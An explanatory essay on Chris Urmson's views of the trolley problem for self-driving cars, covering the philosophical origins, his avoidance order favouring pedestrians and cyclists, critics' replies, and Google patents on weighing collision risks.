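# Chris Urmson on the trolley problem and ethical choices in self-driving cars

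## How Urmson came to be asked about the trolley problem

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in which someone must choose between letting several people die and causing the death of fewer. Philosophers devised the first cases in the 1960s and 1970s to work out when killing is permissible. Around 2013, writers began applying them to self-driving cars, in which software does all the driving and no human is expected to take over. They asked whom such a car should hit if it can no longer avoid hitting someone.

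Chris Urmson is an engineer who led Google's self-driving car project and now runs the self-driving truck company Aurora. In December 2015, he called the trolley problem "a fun problem for philosophers to think about" and said that Google's cars worked hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then things that do not move, according to the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*.

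### The tram driver and the bystander

Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, introduced the original case in 1967, in a paper on abortion and the doctrine of double effect (the idea that one may sometimes cause a harm one foresees but does not intend). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of several. Foot wanted to know why most people think the driver should steer towards the one man but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

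Foot answered that we have a duty not to injure others and a duty to help them, and that the first is generally stricter. The tram driver will kill somebody on either track, so the choice is between killing five people and killing one. The judge would kill one man to save other people from the rioters, and the duty to help does not justify that.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, gave the trolley problem its name and, in a version best known from a 1985 paper, moved the decision from the driver to a bystander next to a switch. This change challenges Foot's answer, because a bystander who throws the switch kills one person instead of merely letting five die. If killing is always worse than letting die, the bystander should leave the switch alone. Yet most people think turning the trolley is permissible. Thomson agreed in 1985 but argued the opposite in 2008.

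Later cases narrowed the puzzle further. In one, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In another, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for organs. People's verdicts differ between cases even though the numbers of lives lost and saved stay the same. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, follows Thomson and the philosopher Frances Kamm in using "trolley problem" only for the underlying question of why some people, using some methods, may kill a smaller number to save a greater number, while others, using other methods, may not.

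Philosophers devised these cases to test moral principles, not to set operating rules for trams. They fixed the outcomes in advance, limited the options to two and left out the law so that they could vary one factor at a time, somewhat as in a controlled experiment.

### From trolleys to cars

A few philosophers saw early that a machine might face a similar choice. Nyholm points out that in 1996 Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to program it either always to put getting to the hospital quickly first, even if that meant running into pedestrians, or never to do so. In a 2009 book on moral machines, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that driverless trains might be among the first artificial systems to face trolley cases.

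The comparison spread once Google's cars were familiar from the news. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo, wrote about the ethics of autonomous cars for The Atlantic in 2013, and in a 2015 chapter described the trolley problem as something that "may now occur in the real world". According to Nyholm, newspapers and magazines took up the idea around 2015. In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues published in 2015, people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own car to protect its passengers. This gave manufacturers a commercial worry as well as a moral one, since customers might refuse a car whose software could put them at risk to save a stranger.

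*Self-driving cars*, an Associated Press story of 19 November 2014 (Pritchard, 2014), opens with a typical example. A large truck coming the other way veers into your lane. You can jerk the wheel left and hit a cyclist, swerve right towards a family on foot, or brake and brace for a head-on crash.

The case only loosely resembles Foot's tram. It has three options instead of two, one of them endangers the people in the car, and nobody can be certain that any of them will kill. Nyholm observes that loose adaptations like this are more common than close copies, in which a car is heading towards five people and could turn into a side road where one person stands. Still, the case keeps the distinction between allowing harm and causing it that Thomson's bystander faces. The truck injures the occupants if the car brakes in its lane, but the car itself injures the cyclist or the family if it swerves.

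The biggest difference is timing. A human driver in that lane has perhaps a second and acts on instinct, while programmers decide the car's response months earlier, and the same response goes into every car that runs the software. Lin told the Associated Press that the matter was so serious because a company would be programming a machine in a way that could foreseeably lead to someone's death. Lin thought carmakers had a duty to show that they had thought hard about such questions and to publish their answers.

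Pritchard found that the companies testing driverless cars were not working on the question. Ron Medford, the safety director of Google's project, said that people were "philosophizing about it" but that, for real-world events, "we really haven't studied that issue". Google was concentrating on the most common driving situations and programming its cars to drive defensively, hoping to avoid the rare occasions when a crash could not be prevented. Lin, who had discussed the ethics with Google, Tesla, Nissan and BMW, knew of only one company, BMW, that had formed an internal group to study it. California's motor vehicle department was raising the question with companies but was not writing rules on it. Bernard Soriano, who led its work on driverless cars, said only that "there will have to be some sort of explanation".

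Medford said only that Google had not done this work, not that the question had no answer or did not deserve one. About a year later Urmson, who ran the technical side of the same project, gave an answer.

### Urmson's career

Urmson came to the subject as a roboticist. In *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (2016), a statement to a United States Senate committee, he listed a faculty post at Carnegie Mellon University and his role as technology director of the team that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. The American military's research agency organised the contest, in which driverless vehicles had to navigate mock city streets among other traffic. Urmson joined Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and led its technical development.

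Google's decision in 2013 to build a car that would do all the driving does much to explain why people put the trolley question to Google in particular. The company made that decision because of a problem with a freeway system it had been developing since 2011. Employees drove to the freeway, switched the software on and were meant to watch over it until their exit, but they stopped watching. Urmson told the senators that drivers could not be trusted to dip in and out of the task when the car encouraged them to sit back. He cited a Virginia Tech study in which people in partly automated cars took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 60 miles an hour a car covers about 1,500 feet in that time. In 2014 Google announced a prototype designed without a steering wheel or pedals. When people asked whom such a car would hit, Google could no longer give the easiest reply, that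 the person at the wheel would decide.

Urmson left Google in 2016 and later co-founded Aurora. Google's project became Waymo, the driverless taxi company. According to Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, Urmson was still Aurora's chief executive in October 2026. By then, the company's trucks regularly drove the interstate between Dallas and Houston.

Aurora began driverless freight runs on that route in the spring of 2025. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that within weeks the truck maker Paccar asked for human observers to return to the cabs of its vehicles. Aurora has since bought tractors from another maker, International, and hired a contractor to convert them. About six months after the launch, the company announced a route of some 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to FreightWaves'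 *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. Mogg (2026) reported in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that by September 2026 Aurora put its total since the launch at more than half a million miles in autonomous mode. In August, Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and a rival, Kodiak, had received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

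The fleet remains small. On 29 July 2026, Urmson told investors that 25 trucks were operating and that there would be a couple of hundred by the end of the year. By late October, Aurora expected to miss its 2026 production target but said it was on track to recover in 2027, according to a Bloomberg photo caption published with *Driverless 18‑wheelers are on a few highways* (Roberts, 2026).

Trucks on a Texas interstate rarely encounter pedestrians or cyclists. Anyone outside a vehicle there is most likely a road worker or a driver who has broken down. Fung describes an eighteen-wheeler changing lanes to make space for a truck on the shoulder. The remarks that drew Urmson into the trolley debate date from an earlier period, when the vehicles were small, slow and surrounded by people on foot.

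### Google's cars in December 2015

On Tuesday 1 December 2015 Urmson spoke at the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a research centre of the federal transportation department. Google published its monthly report on the project the same day. Google had added five prototypes to its public-road tests in November, which brought the fleet to 53 vehicles. The fleet had driven more than 2.2 million miles, about 1.3 million of them (58 per cent) in autonomous mode.

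The Daily Herald reported that the test vehicles had been in 17 crashes, without separating human driving from autonomous driving. In the latest, on 2 November, another car rear-ended a Google vehicle at low speed as it turned right in Mountain View, California, and nobody was hurt. Urmson gave the Senate the same number the following March, but as the count of minor crashes "while driving autonomously", and attributed the vast majority to inattentive driving by other people. Either way, the crashes provided little evidence of how a Google car would behave if it had to hit somebody. According to Nyholm, the first crash that a Google car clearly caused was a collision with a bus in 2016.

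The prototypes were also slow, with a top speed of 25 miles an hour, and drove more than 10,000 miles a week, according to *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016), the Volpe Center's own account of the talk. Google also simulated more than three million miles of driving every day and had a team that thought up abnormal situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road with a giant rubber ball. Urmson explained that when the software met something it could not identify, it should treat it as an anomaly and "give it a little more space".

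The cars were also programmed to drive cautiously. They kept out of other drivers' blind spots, edged away from motorcycles riding between lanes, and waited a second and a half after a light turned green in case someone ran the red. The prototype's body was designed to do less damage in a collision. Google had padded the front with energy-absorbing foam, fitted a flexible windscreen and attached the side mirrors with magnets so that they would break away. These precautions are relevant to Medford's remark because they show that, even if Google had not studied whom its cars should hit, its engineers had planned for the possibility that a car would hit a pedestrian.

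In 2015, test drivers still rode in every vehicle, and the prototypes had removable steering wheels and pedals for them. The finished product would not need a driver.

### Where Urmson discussed the question

The Volpe talk was part of a speaker series called Reimagining Transportation, and most of it was not about dilemmas. Urmson compared annual road deaths to an airliner crashing five days a week, and presented software that constantly monitors the road as a way to reduce them. The newspaper story put the trolley problem in its headline, though the Volpe Center's account of the talk does not mention it. Nyholm includes that headline, credited to the Washington Post, in a short selection showing how press interest in the subject rose and fell.

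Much of the later argument depends on two terms. Vulnerable road users are people on the road without a vehicle body around them, mainly pedestrians and cyclists. Urmson has also called them "unprotected road users". An unavoidable collision is a situation in which every manoeuvre the car can still make ends in hitting someone or something. The truck in the Associated Press example causes one if the driver really has only those three options. If the shoulder is wide enough to pull onto, or the brakes are good enough to stop in time, the result is a near miss.

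Urmson returned to dilemmas or to vulnerable road users on at least three later occasions:

- in the Los Angeles Times, in March 2016, while still at Google
- with the technology magazine PCMag, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2019
- on the podcast of the researcher Lex Fridman, also in 2019

In his Senate testimony of 15 March 2016, Urmson described the padding that protects pedestrians but did not raise the question of whom to hit. By the time of the two 2019 conversations, he was running Aurora, and the subject had become much less hypothetical. In 2018, an experimental Uber car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, had struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the street. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

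## Urmson's reasons for setting the trolley problem aside, and the replies

Urmson answered the trolley question most fully in the Volpe talk in December 2015 and in a March 2019 interview with PCMag's Dan Costa, which Self Driving Cars 360 republished. In 2015 he talked about how people behave in emergencies and what a car can know about the people around it. In 2019 he added that such emergencies hardly ever happen and that the question has no correct answer. Most of the philosophers who reject arguments like these are replying to engineers in general or to other philosophers, and do not mention Urmson.

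### Drivers react and do not deliberate

Urmson told the Volpe audience that the problem was a fun one for philosophers, but that "in real time, humans don't do that". The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that the driver reacts in some way, and may later be proud of the reaction or regard it as just "what happened in the moment". In 2019 he mentioned unnamed studies in which people in a sudden emergency never got as far as reasoning about whose life was more valuable.

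The strongest version of this argument is about fair standards. Learners don't have to say whom they would hit to pass a driving test, and people drive for decades without having an answer. If nobody expects a driver to solve the trolley problem in half a second, it seems odd to keep a self-driving car off the road until its makers have solved it.

Patrick Lin's reply is that programmers, unlike drivers, cannot plead lack of time. A programmed choice "has forethought—and is a deliberate decision", Lin says in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*, in a passage that mentions people at Google but not Urmson. He expected a legal challenge even if the machine did what a human would have done. He also did not think programmers could treat the matter as ordinary optimisation, because the goal in a crash is less clear than in chess or Go. It might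 be to save as many lives as possible or to avoid responsibility for a killing, and these can conflict. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) likewise observes that people often put trolley questions to chief executives, although the questions matter more to the programmers who instruct the software.

An engineer could answer that nobody writes the decision down. Much driving software consists of neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has warned that trolley cases suit rule-based software and so fit poorly with the way engineers work. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts that this objection defeats one kind of proposal, the ready-made crash algorithm. In an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben,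 for instance, the car estimates everyone's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. Keeling thinks philosophers should instead explain what makes one outcome better than another and work with engineers on a design that reflects it.

Engineers who train a network still choose its examples, targets and tests, so the responsibility stays where Lin put it. Urmson's own account also supports Lin. He told the Volpe audience that Google had engineered its system to work hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, so somebody at Google had made at least one such choice in advance. We forgive drivers because they act on reflex, but a company is still responsible for what it decides beforehand.

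### The car cannot tell a nun from a convict

Urmson made a factual claim and a moral one. The factual claim was that Google's cars did not know who was on the pavement or in the crossing, so they could not choose the person it made most sense to hit. The moral claim was that it is not possible to make "a moral judgment of the worth of one individual person" against another, and he gave the example of a convict and a nun. The moral claim is the stronger of the two, because better sensors or face recognition could overturn only the factual one.

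Many people are willing to make such judgments. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in Nature in 2018, visitors to a website chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. For example, the car could stay on course and kill the people on a crossing, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, although participants spared criminals less often than dogs.

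Urmson more plausibly meant that nobody can justify ranking strangers by worth than that people cannot do it. The experiment refutes only the second claim. An opinion survey cannot settle whether a ranking is justified, especially when its participants chose themselves and were disproportionately young, male and educated. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, appointed by the federal transport minister, took the same side as Urmson. Its ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Awad and colleagues pointed out that this rule clashes with the public's preference for sparing the young.

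The argument is narrower than it first appears, however. Urmson's 2019 version of the dilemma sets three children against one old man. Without the ages, the car still faces three people on one side and one on the other. The commission's ninth rule forbids setting victims off against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The software does not have to recognise a Boy Scout troop, one of the Daily Herald's examples, to detect a dozen people ahead. Keeling cautions that a car may not be certain how many people a collision involves, but that is a reason to estimate the number, as the software does with almost everything else on the road, rather than ignore it.

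A self-driving car can also still face a choice between types of road user. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes a bicycle that suddenly enters the car's lane, leaving the car to hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. This choice doesn't depend on anyone's character or biography, and the sensors can tell a bicycle from a car. Urmson accepted this. He said Google tried to put the problem in "a frame that we can actually do something with", and the company framed it by type of road user.

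### Such cases almost never happen

In 2019 Urmson asked Costa whether he had ever had to choose between hitting a wall and hitting a person. Most people never do, he said, and self-driving cars would face the choice even less often because they would be more alert and drive more defensively. His priority was to "make it basically not happen".

Keeling examines a general form of this reasoning under the name the Not Going to Happen Argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

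- Trolley cases are relevant to what morality requires when harm to at least one person is unavoidable and someone must decide how to distribute harm among people whose interests conflict.
- Self-driving cars will not encounter dilemmas like these.
- Therefore, trolley cases are irrelevant to the question of which values a car's software should reflect.

The usual reply is to deny the second premise with a plausible counterexample. In one, a self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves into its path. The car can brake and collide with the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Himmelreich doubts that a car in such a case could make a meaningful choice. A car moving slowly enough to choose could probably avoid the dilemma, and a car moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose who gets hurt.

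Himmelreich's point is persuasive for Google's 25-mile-an-hour prototypes but less so for Aurora's trucks. Urmson told InsideEVs that a vehicle going 15 miles an hour can stop within about 15 feet, whereas a 70,000-pound truck going 70 miles an hour needs 150 to 200 metres. If a truck that needs 175 metres to stop brakes steadily for an obstacle 100 metres ahead, it will reach the obstacle about four seconds later, still travelling at about 46 miles an hour. A truck cannot turn sharply while braking that hard, but four seconds is a long time for a computer, so the software might still be able to choose a lane or the shoulder.

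Keeling then argues that even if the second premise is true, the conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that a type of case is relevant only if cars will actually encounter it. Keeling thinks this further premise is false. The ideal gas law describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law is still useful for predicting how real gases behave. Similarly, a trolley case can isolate a feature that makes a moral difference and may also be present in messier situations.

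To show how, Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill people. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill one person and save the rest. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters, as well as the amount of harm. An engineer could learn this from the case even if it never occurs.

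Keeling also thinks such lessons remain useful under uncertainty. On the standard model of decisions under risk, the software multiplies the probability of each possible outcome of an action by its moral value, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Sensors and data can supply the probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road, but not the moral values. Trolley cases are a way of working out what those values should depend on.

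Urmson used the rarity of trolley cases to decide what to work on first. He did not quite claim that they are irrelevant, so the points above damage a stronger claim than his. If nearly all avoidable injuries come from ordinary driving, a company that wants to prevent injuries should spend nearly all its effort there. Keeling agrees that trolley cases will not help anyone build a car that is better at avoiding harm, but he compares criticising them for this to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver.

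The driving record since then mostly supports him. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent, and in 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians in the data up to March.

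The company compiled those figures itself, but an outside study is broadly consistent with them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, although their rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

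Statistics like these sort crashes by severity and do not record what else the car could have done, so we cannot use them to count how many crashes involved a dilemma. Accounts of individual crashes are more helpful. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Southern California. The car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and the child reportedly had minor injuries, according to Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Waymo said its simulation suggested that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators opened a preliminary evaluation. In June, a Waymo taxi turning right off the Old Kent Road in London collided with an oncoming motorbike, according to O'Malley's (2026) essay on robotaxis and congestion. Neither account mentions anyone else the car could have hit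 instead. Defant also lists failures that resemble the trolley problem even less, such as Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta and entering closed construction zones.

Even so, an event that is rare for each car can be common across a country. Defant quotes 39,254 American road deaths for 2024, at a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies that Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. A dilemma that arose once in a billion miles would probably not have appeared in Waymo's record so far, but it would arise about 3,300 times a year if self-driving cars drove all 3.3 trillion miles. Waymo's city driving is also weak evidence about loaded trucks on freeways. In *Chris Urmson*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Urmson said that problems with trucks on freeways occur more rarely but go "really wrong" when they do. At that time he favoured starting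 in cities, where two vehicles can collide at 25 miles an hour and "probably everybody walks away".

Because trolley-type cases are rare, companies have good reason to work on ordinary driving first and not to delay a car that prevents many injuries. They still need to choose how the car should respond in those cases, since the software will do something when one occurs.

### No correct answer, so propose one and carry on

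Urmson told Costa in 2019 that "there's no correct answer" and that what matters is what "we as a society together" believe to be right. In the process he outlined, the company proposes a rule, and he suggested the one he had described at Volpe. People can then say that they do not want to ride in such a car, or that they can live with it, particularly once they know how small the risk is. Over time this becomes "a societal conversation" about the preferred outcome. He added that, in the meantime, the wish for perfection should not keep an incredible technology off the road.

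This seems at first to contradict the 2015 remark, because a problem on which companies make proposals and the public deliberates is no longer just a fun one for philosophers. The two are consistent if Urmson meant that philosophers may enjoy the puzzle about nuns and convicts while engineers and the public deal with a coarser question about pedestrians, cars and walls. But the coarser question is also ethical, and saying that a car should work hardest to avoid pedestrians answers it. If no answer is correct, Urmson needs to explain why this one is worth proposing.

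One possible account is that the choice is political. Without referring to Urmson, Himmelreich argues similarly that people will never agree on the true moral principles, so they need a compromise that society can broadly accept. Keeling calls this the Wrong Question Argument and agrees that a rule for cars needs broad acceptance, but argues that acceptance is not enough because a society might agree on an immoral rule.

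The Moral Machine makes that worry concrete and exposes a tension between two of Urmson's reasons, that society's preference should decide the matter and that nobody may judge one person's worth against another's. If society prefers to spare the young or to sacrifice criminals, the first reason implies that the car should do so if it can, while the second forbids it, however large the majority. Urmson can keep both reasons only by treating equal worth as a limit on what society may choose, which means accepting that some answers are wrong.

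The procedure also wrongly gives the most influence to customers, who can refuse to ride in a car if they dislike its rule, while a cyclist has to share the road with it. Bonnefon's surveys suggest that customers would like their own cars to protect the passengers. Urmson's proposal happens to favour the people outside the car, which is to its credit, but a competitor could sell cars with a different rule. Urmson did not say who would hold the conversation or how its result would bind a company.

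Urmson's case against delaying deployment is much stronger. Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that most people's mistaken belief that they drive better than average is slowing the adoption of vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Disagreement over a choice that arises once in a billion miles is a poor reason for delay when so many lives are at stake. But the urgency of deployment does not justify putting off the discussion, because a company can publish its rule and invite objections while its cars are already on the road.

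### After the PCMag interview

Urmson has not published a fuller answer since. In the 2019 podcast, Fridman called the trolley formulation "misguided in many ways" and suggested that they not get into it too much. Urmson neither endorsed nor disputed this. He answered the question Fridman went on to ask, about winning public trust, by saying that people should be sceptical and try the technology for themselves.

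In Baillie Gifford's *Aurora*, an October 2023 interview about the company's business, Urmson explained Aurora's "safety case", the structured argument it uses to convince itself that a truck is safe enough to run. The truck must drive proficiently, fail safely and withstand attack or misuse, and the company must keep improving and be trustworthy. Neither Urmson nor the interviewer brought up unavoidable collisions.

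Someone raised the trolley problem again when Urmson took questions at the MIT Mobility Forum in 2026. That April, the hosts of the podcast Smart Driving Cars (2026) complained about the question ("I mean, are you kidding?") and then praised Urmson for making things happen, but they did not repeat his reply.

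## Pedestrians and cyclists first: what the avoidance order says and implies

Urmson described the avoidance order in public at least four times, and the wording changed. In the December 2015 version, a Daily Herald reporter's paraphrase, pedestrians and cyclists come first, other vehicles second and fixed objects last. In March 2016 Urmson told the Los Angeles Times, as quoted by the blog Ethics Alarms, that "our cars are going to try hardest to avoid hitting unprotected road users" and would then "try hard to avoid moving things".

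That same month Urmson spoke at the South by Southwest festival. Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW* illustrates the problem with a scenario in which an old lady, an oncoming car and a box of doll heads are all in the road while another driver tailgates the Google car. According to the article, Urmson explained that Google had programmed its cars to avoid vulnerable road users first, other moving things second and static objects, such as the doll heads, last.

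By March 2019, Urmson was presenting the order as a suggestion. He told PCMag, in an interview that Self Driving Cars 360 republished, that "we might say that the right thing is" for the car to protect pedestrians and cyclists first, and "walls and buildings" last. The earlier versions describe what Google's cars did, which anyone with access to the software could have checked, while this one proposes what a car should do. Urmson no longer spoke for Google by then, and Aurora had nothing on the market, so the change does not necessarily mean he had backed away from his earlier claim. But the 2019 remark is not evidence of how Aurora's trucks behave.

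The second class also changed, from "other vehicles" to "moving things" and back again. A car waiting at a red light is a vehicle, but it isn't moving. It ranks above a wall under the 2015 wording, but under the 2016 wording a car with a family inside ranks with static objects such as the box of doll heads. Urmson can hardly have intended that, but a programmer would have to pick one definition.

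### "Not in armor"

Urmson came closest to justifying the order on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019. Fridman asked whether cars, pedestrians or cyclists bothered him most. Urmson said he worried most about cyclists and pedestrians "because they're not in armor". He said cars are bigger and protect the people inside, "so the ultimate risk is lower there".

Urmson mentioned the lack of armour to explain what worried him, not to rank collisions, but it is also a good reason for the order. It applies to everyone on foot or on a bicycle, so the car does not have to judge anyone's personal worth. But it matters because of how badly people get hurt, which varies within each class. A car that nudges a cyclist at walking pace will probably do less harm than one that hits another car head-on at 50 miles an hour. The lack of armour therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of people on foot,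 which a large enough difference in harm could overturn.

### The smaller thing

Google had earlier given a different answer. In 2014 Sebastian Thrun, who founded the company's research laboratory Google X, said that if a car could not escape a collision, "it would go for the smaller thing". This would usually be best for the passengers, since a lighter object does less damage to the car. Patrick Lin objected, in an email that Ethics Alarms quotes, that "the smaller object could be a baby stroller or a small child". His objection is decisive against Thrun's rule as stated, because people on foot are among the smallest things on the road and the rule would often aim the car at them, whereas Urmson's order puts avoiding them first.

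Ethics Alarms found the same preference for small objects in a Google patent by Dolgov and Urmson (2014), *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*. The patent describes how a car can choose its position within a lane. The software identifies nearby objects and estimates when the car will be alongside each one. It then chooses a sideways distance to keep from each object, weights each distance, and adjusts the car's path accordingly. If there is a bus or truck on one side and a small car on the other, the path shifts towards the small car.

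According to the blog, the reason is that it is safer to crash into something small. The inventors instead say that trucks "may tend to wobble", so their aim is to prevent a collision rather than to choose a less harmful one. Even so, moving half a metre away from the truck brings the self-driving car half a metre closer to the small car. This may well reduce the total danger, but the small car's driver bears a slightly larger share of the danger that remains.

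Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that self-driving cars distribute risk among road users in this way throughout ordinary traffic, and that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" do not avoid the ethical question. For example, according to the cycling site road.cc, Google's car gave cyclists extra space, although in theory this put its own occupants at greater risk. Urmson's argument that dilemmas almost never happen does not apply here, because a car chooses its position in the lane all the time, even if it never has an unavoidable collision.

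Dolgov and Urmson also discuss what to do when the road is too narrow for the self-driving car to keep its desired distance from everything. The software might treat the distance from a pedestrian as a "hard constraint", which it must not violate, and the distance from a guard rail or small car as a soft constraint, which it can violate. Between a motorcycle and a small car, the self-driving car could keep its distance from the motorcycle and pass closer to the small car. Between a motorcycle and a bridge pillar, it would leave the larger gap beside the motorcycle, because the pillar will not move sideways.

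This closely resembles the avoidance order, applied to distances instead of collisions. Google filed the original application in October 2012, three years before the Volpe talk. Urmson's public versions name only pedestrians and cyclists in the top class, but the patent also prescribes keeping well away from motorcyclists, because a collision with any of the three has "more severe consequences". But a patent lists things a system may do, so this one does not establish what Google's cars did.

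### A strict order or a weighted risk

Engineers could build the avoidance order in two ways. In a strict order, any risk to a higher class outweighs every risk to a lower one. In a weighted order, engineers use the standard model that Keeling describes but add a number for the severity of each harm, and the software selects the manoeuvre with the lowest total weighted risk.

Another Google patent shows how weighted risk works. Urmson was not one of its inventors. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, imagine a self-driving car that has stopped behind a large truck and cannot see the traffic light. It could get a better view by moving into the left-hand lane. Before moving, it scores what might go wrong:

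| Possible event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
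| The car can't easily make a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the car plans to go straight, the penalties add up to 8. The inventors value the better view at 30, which leaves a score of 22. That is above their example threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car plans to turn right, the penalties add up to 58 and it stays in its lane.

Hitting a pedestrian is therefore rated 5 times as severe as a collision with an oncoming vehicle and 20 times as severe as one with the truck. Road.cc reported it as "25 times worse", which matches neither comparison, though the site explained that Google used the numbers only for demonstration. They would be alarming as real settings, because with a severity of 50 for the missed turn and 100,000 for the pedestrian, the car would accept up to a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting someone to avoid taking another route.

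With the same severities, weighted risk and a strict order can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an oncoming driver crosses the centre line. If the self-driving car brakes in its lane, there is a 50 per cent chance of a head-on crash. If it pulls onto the verge, it will miss the other car, but there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it will hit a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. Braking scores 0.5 × 20,000 = 10,000, and the verge scores 0.001 × 100,000 = 100. Weighted risk therefore favours the verge, but a strict order rules it out because no reduction in the danger to people in vehicles can justify any added danger to a pedestrian.

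On these figures, a car using weighted risk would choose the verge if the chance of hitting the pedestrian were below 10 per cent. A programmer who thought this too callous could raise the severity assigned to hitting the pedestrian. Above 10 million, the car would stay in its lane in this example. But no finite severity would reproduce a strict order, because the car would still choose the verge if the chance of hitting someone were small enough.

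Taken literally, a strict order would also make driving impossible, because a car that passes a pedestrian always has some chance of hitting them. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher quoted by Ethics Alarms, observed that a car would have to "slow to a crawl" near anyone on the pavement to guarantee that person's safety. Urmson's cars did not do that. A workable version of the order would need to ignore very small risks, apply only in emergencies, or resemble the patent's hard constraint, which keeps the car a set distance from a pedestrian and allows any risk that remains beyond that distance.

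Urmson never specified which he meant. "Then after that" suggests a sequence, while working "the next hardest" to avoid other vehicles suggests a matter of degree. Weighted risk with a very high severity for pedestrians fits the armour argument best. But on that reading, the order only roughly summarises the severities that determine what the car would do, and Urmson has never published them.

### Numbers, speed and fault

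Urmson's order does not resolve the original trolley problem. All six of Foot's track workers are pedestrians, so they all belong to the top class, and the order ranks road users by kind, not by group size. It also gives no answer in one of the Daily Herald's examples, in which the car can hit either the pedestrians in a crossing or a lone pedestrian on the pavement.

If a car must hit either a cyclist or a minibus carrying eight people, a strict order would send it into the minibus, a choice that many people would reject. Software that weighs risks instead can take all eight people into account, provided that it estimates how many are on board.

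Speed also matters. In Teller and Lombrozo's table, a collision with the large truck has half the severity of one with a vehicle approaching from behind, presumably because the truck has stopped at the light. A ranking by class alone would rank the two collisions equally.

The order also doesn't depend on who caused the emergency. A cyclist who ran a red light gets the same priority over a lawfully waiting driver as a cyclist who obeyed every rule. This omission is easier to defend than the others, because nobody should die for a small mistake on a bicycle, and the driver has a steel body and airbags for protection. But the driver has done nothing wrong, which matters to anyone who starts from the legal duty of care.

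### Walls last, and the people inside

Passengers do not appear in any version of the order. Urmson ranked the things a car might hit, and a wall belongs at the bottom of that list because hitting it hurts nobody outside the car, though it may badly hurt the people inside. This was a small problem for Google's slow prototypes, but a car that swerves into a concrete wall at 60 could kill its passengers. Ethics Alarms asked, "Wait, does that mean it will kill me rather than that cyclist?"

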